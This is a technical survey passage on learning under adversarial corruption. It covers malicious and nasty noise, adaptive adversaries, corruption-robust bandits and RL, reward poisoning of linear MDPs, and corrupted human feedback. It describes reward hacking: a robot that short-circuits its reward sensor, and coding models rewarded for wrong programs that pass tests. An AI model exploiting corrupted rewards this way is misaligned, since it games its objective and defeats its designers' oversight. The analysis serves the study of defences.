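If a clean sample is large enough, every rule in the class has about the same error on it as on new data. The sample size needed depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Bshouty and colleagues show that for any class with finite VC dimension, a polynomial number of examples is enough to reach any error above 2η.

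### Rules that toss a coin

The lower bounds change if the learner may output a randomised rule. A filter that tosses a fair coin for each invoice is wrong on half of them, whether f₀ or f₁ is correct. Its error is η/(2(1 − η)) in the malicious example and η in the nasty one. An early paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, showed that randomised rules can tolerate slightly more malicious noise than deterministic ones. Later work reduced the error to 6/7 of the deterministic error with a reasonable amount of data, but left open whether learners could reduce it to half.

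Blanc proves that they can, using a sample whose size grows linearly with the VC dimension. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules from the class and turns it into a probability for each input. In each round, it searches for the rule in the class that, if correct, would make the current probabilities perform worst, and shifts some weight towards that rule. After on the order of 1/ε rounds, no rule in the class would make them perform badly, and the error is within ε of the limit.

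For nasty noise, the best possible error is 1.5η, midway between the previous lower bound of η and the previous upper bound of 2η. It falls to η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs or can estimate it from a clean sample of unlabelled inputs. Such a learner can detect some of the adversary's replacements because they make some kinds of message rarer or more common in the tampered sample than they should be.

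At a noise rate of 5%, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are:

| Noise | What the adversary can change | How it gets its examples | What it sees of the sample | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Inputs and labels | By chance | Examples sent so far | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty | Inputs and labels | It chooses them | Everything | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% if the learner knows the input distribution |
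| Agnostic | Labels only | By a plan fixed in advance | Nothing | 10% | 5% |

Among deterministic rules, choosing the one with the fewest disagreements is optimal under all three kinds of noise. But Blanc shows that no single randomised method achieves the best error for both malicious and agnostic noise, so a designer who randomises has to know which applies. The malicious-noise algorithm is a reasonable compromise, since it guarantees 1.5η under nasty and agnostic noise too.

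The deterministic limits also depend on a single input making up a large share of the data, as the identical invoices do. If every input is rare, the learner can toss the coin for each one in advance and keep the result. The rule is then deterministic, and its error is nearly as low as the randomised rule's.

### Learners with limited computing time

Trying every rule is usually too slow, so Blanc and colleagues compare malicious and nasty noise for learners that run in polynomial time. The result depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one known in advance.

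If it must work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Suppose an efficient algorithm reaches error τ under malicious noise at rate η. Then another efficient algorithm reaches error of about

(1 − η)τ + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. A nasty adversary can do two things that a malicious one cannot, namely remove examples of its choice and look at the whole sample first. The proof deals with these separately.

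Removing a share η of the correct examples leaves data from a different distribution D′. A learner that works for every distribution also works for D′, so its error there is at most τ. With probability 1 − η, an input from D falls in the part the adversary kept, where this bound applies. Otherwise it falls in the removed part, where the learner may always be wrong. The error on D is therefore at most (1 − η)τ + η. This is 2η for the best deterministic error under malicious noise, τ = η/(1 − η), and 1.5η for the best randomised error, which is half that. Blanc's lower bound for nasty noise shows that the added η is unavoidable in general.

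The proof uses the theorem of Blanc and Valiant described below to deal with an adversary that sees the whole sample. It also needs a way to make a learner more reliable. The standard method without noise is to split the data into several parts, train on each, and use a final part to pick the best result. A nasty adversary can coordinate its changes across all the parts, so the trained rules are no longer independent of the data that tests them. Blanc and colleagues show that the standard method can fail under nasty noise and give another that works.

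When the input distribution is fixed and known, nasty noise can be much harder to learn from than malicious noise. For any number r, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. This holds for uniformly distributed inputs if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably invert.

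The construction hides a secret key in the labels. For some inputs, the labels are the bits of a long codeword, each repeated many times. For the others, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key. The codeword determines the key, apart from a short extra string that the learner can find by trying every possibility.

A malicious adversary cannot choose to remove a correct bit. It can add the same input with the opposite label, but the learner then sees the contradiction and treats the bit as missing. Even with many bits missing, the learner can use the code to narrow the codeword down to a short list, then test each candidate on the remaining data. A nasty adversary can replace a correct bit with a false one, which leaves no contradiction. Every codeword consists mostly of zeros, so the adversary needs few changes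 to make the learner see only zeros, whatever the key was.

This result assumes only that there are one-way functions that resist polynomial-time algorithms; they need not resist slower ones. Like the hardness theorem for Massart noise, it does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The limits η/(1 − η) and 2η require no computational assumption.

### Ignoring contradictory examples

The malicious-noise learner in this construction succeeds because it treats a contradiction as evidence of tampering, which many learners do not do. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if its output stays the same when someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. An algorithm that uses only average correlations between features and labels has this property, because the two examples cancel.

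For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, nasty noise is at most about twice as harmful as malicious noise. When a nasty adversary replaces a correct example with a false one, a malicious adversary can get the same result by adding two examples. The first is the correct example with its label reversed, which cancels the original, and the second is the false example. An algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at 10% can therefore be converted into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%. If one-way functions exist, the factor of two cannot be improved in general.

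The class with the unlimited gap is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class has one. Halfspaces do not show such a gap on well-behaved data. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) studies halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs drawn from a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. An efficient algorithm reaches error ε at any malicious noise rate up to a constant multiple of ε, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the number of features. For arbitrary distributions, Kearns and Li's general method tolerates only a rate of order ε/d, which is about 0.01% for 1,000 features and a target error of 10%, ignoring constants.

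Shen extends the result to nasty noise, again at rates of order ε, but with a slightly weaker adversary. The learner requests its data in several batches, and the adversary has to corrupt each batch before the learner requests the next.

### Does seeing the sample help?

Under nasty noise, the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt and can read the sample first. To see how much reading the sample helps, one can compare a sample-adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before changing it, with a sample-oblivious one, which must commit to a changed distribution before the sample is drawn. In the oblivious version of nasty noise, the adversary replaces D with any distribution within total variation distance η of it.

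In the invoice example, reading the sample adds little to the adversary's power. An oblivious adversary can commit to relabelling five invoices in every six. Invoices are 6% of messages, so this changes 5% of the labels and makes most invoice labels false in nearly every sample.

It is easy to invent a learner for which it matters whether the adversary can read the sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe an algorithm that accepts a sample of coin tosses only if the number of ones is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 fair tosses, it accepts about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin a little, but this hardly changes the acceptance rate. An adaptive adversary can make the algorithm accept every time by counting the ones and flipping at most 50 tosses (0.5%).

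The algorithm can counter the adversary by collecting a million tosses, picking 10,000 of them at random, and counting the ones in that subset. The adversary can fix the total number of ones among the million, but the number in the random subset still varies by about 50 in either direction, so the chance of acceptance returns to about 1%.

Blanc and Valiant prove that this defence works in general. Take any algorithm that uses n examples and succeeds against an oblivious adversary. Collect m examples, let the adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run the algorithm on n of them picked at random. For any test of the output, the highest probability of passing that the adaptive adversary can bring about is within ε of the highest that the oblivious one can, if m is of order

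n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴.

Here d is the largest number of values, including the original, that a data point can have after the adversary acts on it. If the adversary can only flip yes-or-no labels, d is 2 regardless of the size of the input space. If it can replace a whole example, d is the number of possible examples, and ln d is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to store an example.

Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to a random mixture of oblivious ones. An algorithm that succeeds against each of these oblivious adversaries also succeeds against the mixture. The proof needs mixtures because a single oblivious adversary cannot always match an adaptive one. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can flip whichever result is rarer, making the sample all zeros or all ones,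 each with probability one half. No single oblivious adversary can produce this, because its examples are independent of one another. Choosing with equal probability between an oblivious adversary that always produces zeros and one that always produces ones gives the same distribution.

Keeping a data set secret from an attacker therefore gives little protection beyond what subsampling already provides. The theorem also makes algorithms easier to design. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) analyses its learner against an oblivious adversary, which is easier because the samples are independent, and then uses the equivalence to extend the guarantee to nasty noise.

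### The cost of subsampling

The bound on m is too large to use directly. For n = 1,000, ε = 10% and label changes only, it is on the order of 10¹⁶ examples. A smaller bound may be possible, but some polynomial increase is necessary. Blanc and Valiant show this with the task of estimating how many of M possible serial numbers are in use from a random sample of those in use. The learner can estimate this from repeated numbers, which are common when few numbers are in use and rare when many are. About √M draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, against an oblivious adversary that can only delete data, because it cannot know which numbers will repeat. An adaptive adversary can find and delete the repeats, so the learner needs about M draws. A general conversion therefore needs at least about n² examples, compared with n⁴ in the theorem.

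The dependence on d is also partly unavoidable. For the usual kinds of noise, subsampling fails for some algorithms unless m is at least of order n ln d, up to logarithmic factors. This is a limit on the subsampling method and does not by itself show that any task is harder against an adaptive adversary. Neither lower bound relies on a computational assumption.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) gives such a task. The learner must estimate an unknown distribution from a known class on an infinite domain. It can do so under Huber contamination, where the false data are independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance. If the adversary sees the sample before adding the same share of false data, no number of examples guarantees an error within a constant multiple of that share. This is consistent with the theorem, because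 an adversary that can add any point from an infinite domain makes ln d infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived. Software stores each input in a finite number of bits, so the theorem applies to any learner that runs on a computer, although the required sample size grows with the number of bits.

### The premise of a fixed distribution

The equivalence assumes that the clean examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution D. The adaptive adversary may read the whole sample, but the learner's actions do not change D. Blanc, Lange and colleagues distinguish this adversary from the adaptive adversaries of online learning, which can change the distribution of inputs in response to the learner's earlier behaviour.

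A coding model satisfies the premise while its policy is frozen. It can write one program for each of many randomly drawn tasks, and an adversary can read all the programs before falsifying 5% of the verdicts. Training on a random subset of the programs then protects against the adversary's knowledge of the batch. Once the verdicts change the policy, the next batch comes from a different distribution that depends on the earlier false verdicts, and subsampling the new batch cannot remove that dependence.

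## Corruption budgets in bandits and reinforcement learning

Bandit theory studies learners whose next data depend on what they have already learned. A stochastic bandit has K actions, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward for that arm alone. To find the best arm, it must try worse ones, and its regret is the average reward it gives up by doing so.

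The corruption rate is a poor guide to how much reward a learner loses when it chooses its own data, because an early false reward can change which data it collects later. In active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, the learner pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward is clearly below another's. In a run of T rounds, an arm's average after n pulls is accurate to within about √(log(T)/n), so an arm whose true average trails the best by a gap Δ is dropped after about log(T)/Δ² pulls. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an adversary can get the best arm dropped by falsifying rewards in about the first log T rounds. The learner never pulls that arm again, so later honest rewards cannot correct the mistake. The corruption rate over the whole run tends to zero as T grows, but the learner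 loses reward in every remaining round.

Contextual bandits, where the learner also observes a situation in each round, are no safer. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) describes an attack that makes a standard algorithm take the attacker's preferred action in almost every round, using total corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

Lykouris and colleagues therefore limit the total amount of corruption and let the adversary decide when to spend it. In each round the learner sets a probability for each arm, and nature draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and all past choices, and may change any of the rewards. Only then does the learner draw an arm and receive its possibly false reward. The corruption budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in each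 round:

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C,

where r is the true reward and r̃ the reported one. With pass-or-fail rewards, this sum is the number of rounds in which the adversary falsifies at least one arm. One of the motivating cases is click fraud, in which a bot keeps triggering a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

### Learners at several speeds

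A learner that knows C can protect itself by being slower to drop arms. The adversary can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner widens its margin of error by that amount. An arm with gap Δ is then pulled about log(T)/Δ² + C/Δ times, which adds about log(T)/Δ + C to the regret. However, the learner incurs the C term even if nobody corrupts anything.

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must choose its changes before this draw, so only about one of C units of corruption reaches the slow copy, which tolerates it by using a slightly wider margin of error. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy runs out of arms because it wrongly dropped the best one, the learner plays an arm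 that the slow copy still has. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling defence also works by making a random choice after the adversary has acted.

A learner that does not know C can run about log T copies and use copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). If C is 1,000, the tenth copy runs about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one unit of corruption. False rewards may mislead the faster copies, but the tenth copy eventually drops every bad arm for them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

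Σₐ [(KC log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δₐ] × log(KT/δ),

where the sum covers every arm except the best. The budget appears here divided by the gap Δₐ. The robust copy needs about 1/Δₐ² pulls to drop an arm and gets a turn only about once in C rounds, so the learner may keep pulling a bad arm for a long time.

### Adding the cost of corruption

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, separate the cost of corruption from the ordinary cost of learning. Their regret bound is of order

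KC + Σₐ (log T / Δₐ) × log((K/δ) log T).

With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the corruption term falls from about 900,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their algorithm never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs of growing length and pulls each arm about 1/Δ̂² times per epoch, up to a logarithmic factor, where Δ̂ is the gap it estimated in the previous epoch. Arms that look bad still get a few pulls, so the best arm can recover if the adversary makes it look bad in one epoch. Because each estimate uses only one epoch's rewards, old corruption soon loses its effect.

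The factor K remains because an adversary can use its whole budget in one epoch to make the best arm look as poor as the rest. The algorithm then treats all K arms as equally promising and pulls each about C times in the next epoch, which becomes K times as long. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of each epoch in advance and give the spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This reduces the corruption term to order C, or about 1,000 in the example. Earlier methods had also reached order C, but they need more computation because they solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of order log T + C for a simpler method, which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each arm.

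No algorithm can guarantee regret below order C, even if it knows C in advance. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, which uses C of the corruption budget on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the learner picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about C in reward.

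A bound of order C is therefore reassuring only if corruption becomes rarer as learning goes on. If someone corrupts a constant share η of rounds, then C = ηT, and the bound allows an average loss of order η per round, however long learning continues. In the running example, if 2% of a million programs are wrong but accepted, the learner receives 20,000 false rewards.

### Corrupting before or after the draw

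These results assume a weak adversary, which commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm. A strong adversary sees the drawn arm first and changes only that arm's reward. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies the strong adversary and counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives toward the corruption budget.

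A strong adversary's budget lasts longer than a weak one's. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the adversary can hide the good arm by reporting 0 for it, up to a budget of 100. A weak adversary uses one unit in every round, whichever arm the learner draws, and runs out after 100 rounds. A strong adversary uses one only when the learner draws the good arm, so the learner sees only zeros until its 101st draw of that arm. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, the learner wastes at least 450 draws on the others on average. With K arms and a budget of C, it wastes at least C(K − 1)/2. Bogunovic and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order, which holds even if the learner knows C.

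Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference between the adversaries is equivalent to a difference in counting. Let cₜ(a) be the change that the adversary plans for action a in round t. The two totals are

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)| and C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|,

where aₜ is the action that the learner takes. A strong adversary can write down its plan for every action beforehand and then carry out only the relevant part, so a guarantee against it is the same as a guarantee in terms of C. A guarantee against a weak adversary is one in terms of C∞, which is never smaller than C.

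If a test suite would accept at least one wrong program for each task, C∞ rises by 1 with every task, even if the coding model never writes such a program. C rises only when the model writes one, so C depends on the policy, although the theorems treat the limit on C as given.

### Linear bandits

With very many actions, a learner cannot try each one and has to generalise. In a linear bandit, every action has d known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Without corruption, the best achievable regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. With a known budget, the corresponding rates are

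d√T + dC against a strong adversary, and d√T + √d·C∞ against a weak one.

With 100 features, one unit of corruption can reduce the reward by about 100 units in the first case and 10 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reach the first rate, even when the available actions change from round to round. Their learner estimates the weights by least squares. A false reward does the most damage when it belongs to an action unlike those the learner has tried before, because few other data contradict it. The algorithm therefore gives each observation the weight

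min(1, α/u),

where u is the learner's uncertainty about that action's reward. This limits the shift from each unit of corruption to α, measured relative to the statistical uncertainty of the estimate, and the total shift to αC. With α of about √d/C, the total is about √d, the same order as the effect of ordinary noise.

Liu and colleagues reach the weak-adversary rate by drawing every action at random from a carefully chosen distribution. The randomness is essential because a weak adversary, though it must commit to its corruption in advance, can predict the next action of a deterministic algorithm. Any deterministic algorithm can therefore lose order dC∞.

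In an adversarial linear bandit, the unknown weights can also change in every round. Learners usually handle this by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action they drew, which makes the estimates correct on average. But if the learner draws an action with probability 1%, a false reward of 1 for it counts as 100, and a strong adversary can save its budget for the rounds in which that action is drawn. A weak adversary would have to corrupt about 100 rounds for each one in which the action was drawn.

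Liu and colleagues obtained a rate of √(d³T) + dC against the strong adversary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) improved this to d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its estimator uses a separate radius, instead of the inverse of each action's probability, to control the influence of that action's rewards. The learner must know C. For a continuous set of actions, the method first replaces the set with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so there is still no efficient algorithm with this rate.

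### When the learner does not know the budget

A strong adversary can easily mislead a learner that does well on clean data. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, a corruption budget of 2R can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

A two-arm example shows why. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. In a clean environment the second arm gives 0, so a learner with regret of at most R pulls it at most 2R times. In another environment the second arm gives 1, but the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner sees the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. The adversary changes the rewards by at most 2R in total, while the learner loses 0.5 in almost every round. Over a million rounds with R = 1,000, the adversary falsifies at most 0.2% of the rewards and the learner loses about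 499,000 in total reward. With d features, a budget of order R/d can be enough, according to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026).

A learner with near-optimal regret on clean data therefore cannot withstand an unknown budget much above √T. He et al. show that their algorithm keeps its regret at order d√T for budgets up to that level. A learner that tolerates larger budgets must have higher regret when there is no corruption, in effect because it explores more.

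The problem is milder against a weak adversary, which would have to use 1 unit of its budget in every round to hide the second arm. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a rate of d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞ for an unknown budget, both when the situations are independent and when they form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before. Bogunovic and colleagues show that if the situations vary enough on their own, a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward is robust even to a strong adversary and does not need to know C.

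### Errors that stay with an action

A linear model may also be wrong by a fixed amount on each action, which is called misspecification. The observed reward is again a linear part plus an error. In a corrupted linear bandit, the true reward is the linear part, whereas in a misspecified one it is the observed average, which the linear model does not fit exactly. If no error exceeds ε, switching between these two definitions of the true reward changes the regret by at most 2ε per round.

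The errors never stop, so the budget grows to C = εT. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove a regret bound for n rounds and k actions of order

√(dn log k) + εn√d,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows in proportion to time and exceeds the model's own error by a factor of √d. With 100 features and an error of at most 0.01, the learner may lose about 0.1 in every round.

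The factor √d comes from a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Suppose one action pays 1 and all others pay 0, and the actions' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular. A linear model that predicts 1 for the good action then predicts almost 0 for every other action, so it fits the rewards to within a small ε. But the zeros that the learner receives from other actions reveal nothing about where the good one is. Lattimore and colleagues show that finding an action within δ of the best can require at least

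½ exp((d − 1)ε² / (8δ²))

trials, even without noise. For d = 1,001 and δ = 2ε, that is about 19 trillion. If the learner settles for an action within about 92ε of the best, fewer than 8,000 trials are enough.

Supervised learning avoids this extra factor. When test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the typical prediction error approaches ε, since large errors on rare inputs hardly affect the average. A bandit learner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and the prediction for that action may be the least accurate.

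A single action that fits the linear model badly can be enough to make a learner lose reward in proportion to T. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows this for any algorithm with optimal regret of order d√T on truly linear problems. With about √T actions, such an algorithm can try some poor-looking action only a few times, so if that action is actually the best, the algorithm will probably miss it. The loss need not continue for ever if the number of actions is finite. The lower bound in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) grows with T only until T reaches about the number of actions, after which a learner could have tried them all and stopped relying on the features.

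Whether a fixed error causes lasting harm depends on its size relative to the gaps between actions. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds that efficient learning becomes impossible in the worst case once ε exceeds about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a class of problems in which standard algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than T, even with large errors. Liu and colleagues obtain similar results when each action's error is proportional to its gap from the best action, so the best action has no error. This can permit large errors on clearly bad actions, provided they do not make those actions look best. A wrong program that passes its tests falls outside this case, because its false reward of 1 equals the reward of a correct program.

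Trying every action helps only if the observed rewards are true, and a fixed test suite repeats its errors.

### Corrupted episodes and preferences

In full reinforcement learning, an episode has several steps, and an adversary may falsify both the rewards and the states that follow an action. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) reports that early robust methods for learners that collect their own episodes tolerated a corrupted share of at most order 1/√T for T episodes, which is about 0.1% for a million episodes. A policy-gradient method from 2021 withstands a constant share, even if the adversary adapts to the learner. A constant share still leaves some error that no method can remove, as in Huber's model. This limit carries over from bandits, because a bandit round is an episode with a single decision.

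Offline learning, from a fixed set of past episodes, also depends on which situations the data cover. If only 1% of the episodes reach some situation, an attacker who may alter 1% of the data can falsify all the data about it. Mandal and colleagues study this problem for human feedback, where the data are pairs of trajectories (records of whole episodes), each pair labeled with the preferred trajectory. An attacker may alter a share ε of the pairs and labels. They call this Huber contamination, though the attacker reads the data before choosing what to change, as under nasty noise.

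Their method begins with a reward model fitted by trimmed maximum likelihood. It fits the model to all comparisons, keeps the share 1 − ε that the model finds most probable, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model still consistent with the data. The analysis assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The loss relative to a target policy depends on coverage:

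| Assumption about the data | Loss as a function of ε | Size of the ε factor at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| They cover every direction in feature space (uniform coverage) | ε × exp(√(ln(1/ε))) | 0.09 |
| They have a low relative condition number, a weaker condition | ε^(1/4) for small ε | 0.32 |
| They have a bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 |

The full bounds multiply these factors by powers of the number of features and the episode length, so they can be much larger. The learner must also be given ε.

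Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead treat false labels as rare outliers. Their method gives each comparison its own error term and penalises the terms' total size, so that most stay at zero. Under regularity conditions, it recovers the true reward as the data grow, provided the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. The guarantee therefore does not cover data in which a constant 1% of the labels are false.

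In online preference learning, the learner can choose what to compare. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that produces one trajectory per episode, which an annotator compares with a fixed reference. A strong adversary sees the honest label and may flip it, up to C times in T episodes. The learner knows an upper limit on C and, as in the algorithm of He and colleagues, gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about. It sets each weight before the label exists, so the adversary cannot use that label to influence the weight.

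Ni and Lai measure a policy by its average reward over the worst share α of its trajectories. If the learner knows how actions lead to new situations, the regret is of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Concentrating on the worst tenth of outcomes, α = 0.1, multiplies the ordinary term by about 3 and the corruption term by 10, because a flipped label may affect exactly the trajectories that count most. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry formula and reward differences of up to 4, κ is about 0.018, which makes both terms about 57 times larger than they would be with κ = 1. Choices between trajectories of very different quality are almost certain, so they carry little information about the exact difference.

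This result assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. It needs no assumption about the coverage of an existing data set, because the learner explores for itself. When the sets of states and actions are finite, the bound gains another term if the learner must also discover how actions lead to new states.

### When poisoning is cheap

Standard learners, which have no defence against corruption, are vulnerable in some environments but not in others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) characterises the difference for linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs), in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker sees each action before changing its reward and tries to make the learner follow a target policy in almost every episode. An environment is attackable if the attacker can succeed against any learner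 whose regret grows more slowly than T, using total corruption that also grows more slowly than T.

The test searches for a false reward function that leaves the rewards along the target policy's path unchanged and makes every other action in the situations on that path worse by a positive margin. If such a function exists, the attacker reports false rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy. These departures soon become rare, so the corruption per episode tends to zero. This does not contradict the guarantees for robust learners, since a successful attack on one of them requires more total corruption than the budget it was designed to withstand.

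If no such function exists, shared features protect the learner. Suppose two actions share a single feature, with value 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, and the true weight is 0.6, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. An attacker who wants the learner to keep taking the first action without tampering indefinitely must leave its reward at 0.3. That reward implies a weight of 0.6, and therefore a reward of 0.6 for the second action. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the second reward without changing the first.

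The test is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently, but it requires knowledge of the environment. When no suitable function exists, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that a successful attack needs a corruption budget proportional to T, even against a standard learner. This applies to attacks that make the target action look strictly best in every situation on the target path. They also tested the prediction on more realistic environments, using learned features that were approximately linear. Environments that the test classed as robust were markedly harder to poison, though the proof covers only the linear approximation.

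## Why some false rewards cannot be detected from the reward alone

Robust bandit algorithms assume that the total corruption is limited, but if a learner settles on behaviour with a fixed false reward, the corruption will eventually exceed any limit. Everitt and colleagues studied this case in their 2017 work on corrupted reward channels and asked what a learner can find out from the reward alone.

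### Corruption fixed to a state

Their model is the corrupt reward Markov decision process (corrupt reward MDP). It has a finite set of states, actions that move the learner between them, and a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. A corruption function φ turns the true reward into the observed one:

r̃(s) = φ(s, r(s)).

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. So φ(shower, r) = 1 whatever the true reward r is, while in a room where the sensor works, φ(s, r) = r. Because φ does not change over time, the robot gets the same false reward every time it stands in the shower.

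The robot knows the class of environments it may face, but not which one it is in. It sees only the states, its own actions and the observed rewards. A policy's worst-case regret is the largest difference, across all environments in the class, between the true reward that the best policy for that environment earns and the true reward that this policy earns there.

### Mirror-image environments

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for the class that contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. For this class, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

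The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s) and φ⁻(s, x) = φ(s, 1 − x).

The observed reward in the mirror image is φ(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = φ(s, r(s)), the same as in the original. A policy therefore takes the same actions and visits the same states in both environments. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that earns G over t steps in the original earns t − G in the mirror image.

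Let M and m be the highest and lowest true reward that any policy can earn in the original. The highest true reward in the mirror image is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The theorem follows by choosing the environment in which M − m is largest.

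For example, suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between the shower and baking cakes, and its sensor reads 1 for both. In one environment, an hour of baking is worth 1 and an hour in the shower is worth 0. In another, these values are reversed. A robot that only bakes loses nothing in the first environment and 100 in the second. One that divides its time equally loses 50 in both, half the worst possible loss.

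The invoice example for malicious noise also had two rules that produce the same data, but the noise rate limited how many messages could be in dispute. Here every state is in dispute, because a completely honest environment can produce the same observed rewards as one in which the sensor inverts every reward. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

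### Two corrupt states are enough

Their second result allows much less corruption. Designers may guarantee that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory that built the robot. Of the remaining n risky states, at most q are corrupt. The result does not limit the size of each false reward, so a corrupt state such as the shower can have a very high observed reward and a very low true one.

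Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment. The learner can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

They consider two agents. One maximises the observed reward. The other is Bayesian: it starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment in the class, updates it on what it observes, and maximises the expected true reward. It treats the observed reward only as evidence, so it can avoid a state whose reward looks suspicious. Yet for any n of at least 2, there is a class of easy environments, with at most two corrupt states in each, where both agents have a long-run regret of

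1 − 1/n per step.

True rewards in this class lie between 1/n and 1, so no policy could do worse.

The construction is simple for n = 10. Each of ten actions leads straight to one of the ten risky states, and any safe states are worth only 0.1. The agent tries all ten risky states and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. At least three environments in the class fit these observations:

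| | State 1 | States 2 to 8 | State 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward if states 1 and 10 are corrupt | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
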